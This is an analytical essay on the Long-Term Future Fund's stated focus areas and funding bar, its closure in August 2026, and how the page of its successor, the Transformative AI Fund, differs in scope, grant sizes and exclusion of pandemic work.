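### The call for applications in December 2024

The managers were blunter with applicants. In December 2024, when they invited proposals for a funding round in the first quarter of 2025, they wrote that they expected "the clear majority of projects we support" to concern existential risk from AI. The deadline was 15 February, with decisions due by the end of March. The fund had been taking applications at any time, and was trying rounds again so that applicants would know when to expect an answer.

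They also named areas of work more plainly than on the fund page:

- research on existential risk and transformative technologies, mainly AI
- support for other people working on these
- field-building and better reasoning, both among people in the field and among important decision-makers
- better global governance of transformative technologies, again mainly AI

The groups the fund frequently supported included independent researchers, event organisers, early-stage organisations, and promising individuals who wanted to change careers. The fund page's wording about training nearly leaves out the career changers. The call does not mention pandemics or nuclear war, though its first area is broad enough to include engineered pathogens.

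The managers promised to update the website and the application form "in the next few days", and asked readers to bear with them if the details did not match. Some readers found that the link to the form led to an error page. The managers did not update the focus areas. In the spring of 2026 applicants were still reading that "many" grants dealt with AI, more than a year after the managers had predicted a clear majority. "Many" was true, but less useful than the managers' own prediction.

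### The funding bar

A proposal that fit the page's description also had to score above a threshold, which the managers called the funding bar. None of the copies of the page mentions a threshold. The fund explained the system in an August 2023 post by Parikh and Linchuan Zhang. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above the bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because the fund had more good applications than before and unusually few donations.

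Parikh and Zhang illustrated this with invented grants blended from real applications. With $1 million to spend over six months, the fund might pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to move into AI safety. It would need about $5 million before it paid $15,000 for a Spanish translation of a series of AI blog posts, and $7.5 million before it paid $10,000 to train staff at longtermist organisations in project management. All three grants fit the focus areas.

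Zhang gave a more painful example. A recent graduate of a top university, above average but not exceptional, wants several months of funding for research that a well-known mentor likes but the managers find unexciting. Zhang thought the typical application of this sort would have scored just above the bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. Such a graduate could have read the same description in both periods and would not have known that the answer had changed. The managers estimated that they would have rejected 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the stricter bar that followed.

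The bar also affected causes differently. At the lowest funding level, $100,000 for six months, Parikh and Zhang included a $4,000 biosecurity grant but noted that some managers and advisers would fund no biosecurity with so little money. That preference for AI is much stronger than a reader would infer from the opening sentence, which puts AI and pandemics side by side.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the funding bar had peaked around September 2023 and was back to its early-2023 level by March 2024. Meanwhile, they had raised the bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, because other funders had become interested. Smith's celebrated results were in this field, so applicants who took the featured grant as a guide would have been entering an area where the bar had just risen.

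Another of the page's success stories had barely passed. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people in AI safety, received $99,330 for digital infrastructure. The manager who investigated the grant strongly favoured it, but two others who looked at it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar, and it went to a vote. The fund tended to favour a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were more neutral, because it expected this to find more big successes than consensus would.

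A link to the invented examples would have made the page more helpful. Adding the number 2.9 would have helped little, since a score means little to anybody outside the fund and the bar kept moving. The managers worried that applicants would tailor their proposals to the examples, and asked them not to, but the posts were public anyway. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of examples, this time nine real grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for a three-year PhD on how predictable AI systems are. Seven concerned AI, two concerned biosecurity, and none concerned nuclear war or institutional reform.

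## The closure notice and the successor's page (August to December 2026)

Applicants were still reading the old focus areas in the spring of 2026. On 11 August, EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund. *Transformative AI Fund* (Etherington, 2026) gives that date for both announcements. "Transformative AI" usually means AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

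The fund page's old address now leads to a notice a few lines long, with links to an explanation of the closure, the new fund's page, and a legacy page for the old fund, which takes no applications or donations. In the notice itself, EA Funds doesn't explain why the fund closed or what would happen to money already donated. By early November EA Funds had also dropped the fund from its list of funds, which now has four entries, as it did in 2017.

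Over nine years the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Beckstead's five grants, which caused much argument in 2018, made up less than 3% of the money.

### Why the managers stopped

Caleb Parikh, the outgoing lead, explained the decision in a forum post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). He wrote that he and the other managers had decided to step back, but he spoke for himself about the reasons and warned that his colleagues might disagree with some of them.

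One reason was that other grantmakers now did most of what the fund did. Few others were making grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers had large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. Parikh did not conclude that the field had enough grantmakers. Staff at AI companies may soon give away billions of dollars, and he thought there had hardly been a better time to get involved.

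He did doubt that more hours spent evaluating applications would help much with those billions. He thought it mattered more for somebody to notice important ideas that others underrate, and then act on them. He argued that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The fund had therefore relied mostly on people who did such work for a living and assessed grants on the side. But those people had other work they thought more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors choose grants and share their cost.

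EA Funds has instead given the new fund a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who had run an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. It hopes to repeat the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it credits mainly to that fund's head going full-time and hiring a team. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help greatly with handling large numbers of small grants. It is not yet clear whether they will also spot odd, unfashionable projects, because the new fund has not published any grants.

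The last reason was legal. Most of the fund's grants were well within what the Centre for Effective Altruism could do, but many of those Parikh was keenest on went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took up a lot of time and created legal or reputational risk for the Centre. In 2020 the Centre's ability to handle grants to individuals had been one of the fund's advantages, but by the end Parikh was adjusting what he would consider to suit the Centre's circumstances. He thought the Centre was being reasonable but did not want to keep working that way.

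An applicant could not have learned this from the fund page. The managers still listed advocacy as something they supported, and had featured the grant that started Palisade Research. Such grants were still possible, but the person running the fund had become warier of some of them than the text suggested. The new fund is also open to such grants, and Parikh says the Centre is working to make them easier.

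### Why the name went too

EA Funds did not hand the fund's name to Lundin. Parikh argued against doing so because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. A new name also prompts donors and applicants to take a fresh look at the fund.

This argument is sensible, though the Centre kept the fund's name when it replaced Beckstead with a committee in 2018. A new name might have helped donors then too.

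Parikh added in a footnote that the scope was somewhat different. He wrote that the old remit was broadly longtermist, but that in practice the fund had concentrated mainly on AI in recent years. In the fund page's focus areas, the managers had said only that "many" grants dealt with AI. Much further down, among the reasons not to donate, they had said more plainly that grants so far had prioritised AI.

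### The remaining money

The fund had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023, so it did not close for lack of money. The managers set aside three-quarters, about $2.8 million, for existing applications and longtermist projects. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund.

Parikh's post gives two consecutive versions of this plan. In the first, the whole balance passes to "[new fund]", a placeholder he left in the text, and the old managers oversee up to three-quarters of the money. In the second, they spend that share themselves. They have the final say over that share in both versions.

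Much of that part was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. When several funders want to support the same project, Lightcone Commons divides the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if one funder were giving $10 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $2.5 million, they would pay $80,000 and $20,000 towards a $100,000 project that both wanted. Parikh expected the round to distribute $15–25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the funders. The round's grants were decided by mid-November.

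Applicants who had allowed the fund to share their proposals did not need to apply again, because the managers had already passed the proposals on. The managers also kept considering pending applications themselves.

One reader of Parikh's post raised conflicts of interest. Habryka was a manager of the fund and the founder of the platform, and Lightcone had agreed to waive its fees on the fund's money, normally 5%, or $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. The reader welcomed the waiver but thought the bigger problem was bias in who gets the money, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable if people recognise it. That seems right, and it was just as true of the fund's ordinary grants, going back to Beckstead's first, which went to somebody he knew.

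Parikh wrote that the managers owed it to donors to do as much good as possible within the fund's scope. He defended the use of Lightcone Commons as "comfortably" within that scope, partly because most of the money would go to work on AI. The seed grant is also within scope, at least for the new fund's main work on catastrophic risks. But any donor who was drawn by the word "pandemics" in the opening sentence has now helped to start a fund that turns away most pandemic work. The complaint is modest, because three-quarters of the balance was still open to biosecurity.

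The fund was also still due to receive some money indirectly after it closed to donations. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, runs a pooled fund for catastrophic risks that had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund since 2023. Its staff said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that part of what donors gave to the pool before October 2026 would still go to the old fund, because the old fund's managers planned a last round of grants late in the year.

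### The new page beside the old one

The new fund has its own page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The table compares it with the last known text of the old page, from spring 2026.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics | Transformative AI, mainly its catastrophic risks |
| Recipients | Not spelled out in the focus areas | Individuals, new organisations, and existing ones with new projects |
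| Grant size | Not given | Usually $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 |
| Field-building | Described as training, recruitment and infrastructure | Named |
| Forecasting | Only among past grants | Named |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Welcome | Excluded, except where they overlap with AI |
| Long-term thinking | Promoted | Not mentioned |
| Digital sentience and flourishing futures | Not mentioned | Welcome, but expected to be a minority |
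| Reasons not to donate | Seven | One |

The rows on recipients and size would have prevented the 2018 quarrel. Under the present wording, a donor could fairly object to Beckstead's $488,994 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was far above the new range and went to an established organisation that had not proposed a new project.

The page is a less reliable guide at the lower end. Some of the old fund's grants were tiny, such as Amrita Nair's $1,000 and Joshua Clymer's $1,500. EA Funds says only that grants are "typically" above $10,000, which doesn't rule out grants this small, but somebody who needs $1,500 may well read the range and not apply.

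People who want to change careers have another reason to hesitate. The item on training has barely changed and still seems aimed at people already in the field. Further down the page, EA Funds argues that fellowships, courses and research programmes already exist to develop people, but that there is much less help for starting the organisations that would employ them. EA Funds does not rule out upskilling grants, which the old fund regularly made. A reader would still guess that a founder has a better chance than a student, which fits what EA Funds said at the launch about the shortage of organisations.

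The case for donating also changed. On the old page, the managers started from the moral claim that most people who will ever live are yet to be born, then presented AI and engineered diseases as things that might harm those people or prevent them from existing. The new page omits this argument, the word "longtermist" and the promotion of long-term thinking. EA Funds instead makes a case that a donor who cares only about people alive today can accept: the arrival of advanced AI may be one of the most important events in history and might go badly, and a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens at all.

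That probably explains why some of the seven warnings have disappeared. The page has less need to warn off donors who give little weight to future people if its appeal no longer depends on future people. The warning about established organisations is also unnecessary when the page's first sentence is about early-stage grants. The old managers had advised donors who would rather aim for an extremely good future than merely prevent disaster to look elsewhere, but those donors can now find "flourishing futures" in the list. The list also adds digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, so the new fund is wider than the old one in these two respects.

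The loss of the warning about room for more funding matters, because the one that remains is for people who doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous. A donor who is convinced about AI might still wonder whether a small fund needs the money when other grantmakers have moved in and billions more may be coming. EA Funds answers that new organisations must exist before large donors can support them, and that many institutions don't make grants this small. At the launch it also told potential donors that most of the grants would achieve little or nothing, that a few big successes would have to make up for the rest, and that anybody who disagreed with this approach might have good reason not to give. EA Funds could easily have put that under the heading about reasons not to donate.

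EA Funds also tells donors on the page that they can draw on a full-time team "that sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes". When the fund opened, Lundin was still looking for the one other full-time grantmaker, so this described the team EA Funds intended to have.

### A pandemic project under both texts

Suppose an engineer wanted $60,000 to test cheap air filters that could slow the spread of a deadly new virus in schools and hospitals. Under the old text she could have applied, since the managers named pandemics as an example of the other risks they would consider, and the tests would have counted as technical research. Her project would still have had to meet the funding bar, which could be hard for biosecurity work when money was short.

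Her project fits the new fund in size and stage, but she is not eligible because it has no connection with AI. EA Funds states that "for now" it does not fund biosecurity or nuclear work beyond their intersections with AI. It sees fewer opportunities there and has little expertise of its own. She could apply if she proposed to study whether a chatbot could help somebody make such a virus. It is harder to tell whether a project like Jade Zaslavsky's, which used machine learning to detect genetic engineering in pathogens, would qualify. AI was the tool, not the source of the danger, and the page does not define an intersection clearly enough to settle the question.

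The exclusion is bad news for the engineer, but she learns of it before writing a proposal. FJehn had to infer what the old fund would not pay for from the grants it made.

Donors may not learn of it so easily. The fund's entry on the donation site Every.org, *Transformative AI Fund*, has almost the same list of focus areas but omits the sentence on biosecurity and nuclear work. Readers can see that the fund is about AI, but someone who remembers the old fund could assume that a little of the money still goes to work on pandemics.

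### Waiting for a record

EA Funds promised to publish regular reports on the new fund, quarterly at first. The reports are to include breakdowns by cause and grant size, an assessment of impact, and write-ups of representative grants that explain why they were made. Grants that have to stay private will appear only in the totals. In 2023, nobody at the old fund could supply a good breakdown by cause. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and is not yet on the fund's page.

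Giving What We Can is waiting for evidence of this kind. It evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and relied on that fund for its recommendations, but Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the result does not carry over to the new fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. Donors can give to the new fund through Giving What We Can's platform, but the organisation does not recommend it.

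Its staff did count the seed grant in the fund's favour, because the old managers could have granted that money themselves. But the grant is a fairly weak signal. Parikh advises the new fund, and he had a practical reason for the grant, since a fund starting from zero would have to raise money before it could promise any.

EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Giving What We Can wanted to complete several evaluations in this area during 2026. Of the eight evaluators it approached, only one was ready, a Longview Philanthropy fund for nuclear weapons policy. Longview was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, the only other fund the catastrophic-risk pool had relied on. Most of what donors put into the pool from October onwards will therefore probably stay there until the 2027 evaluations are finished.
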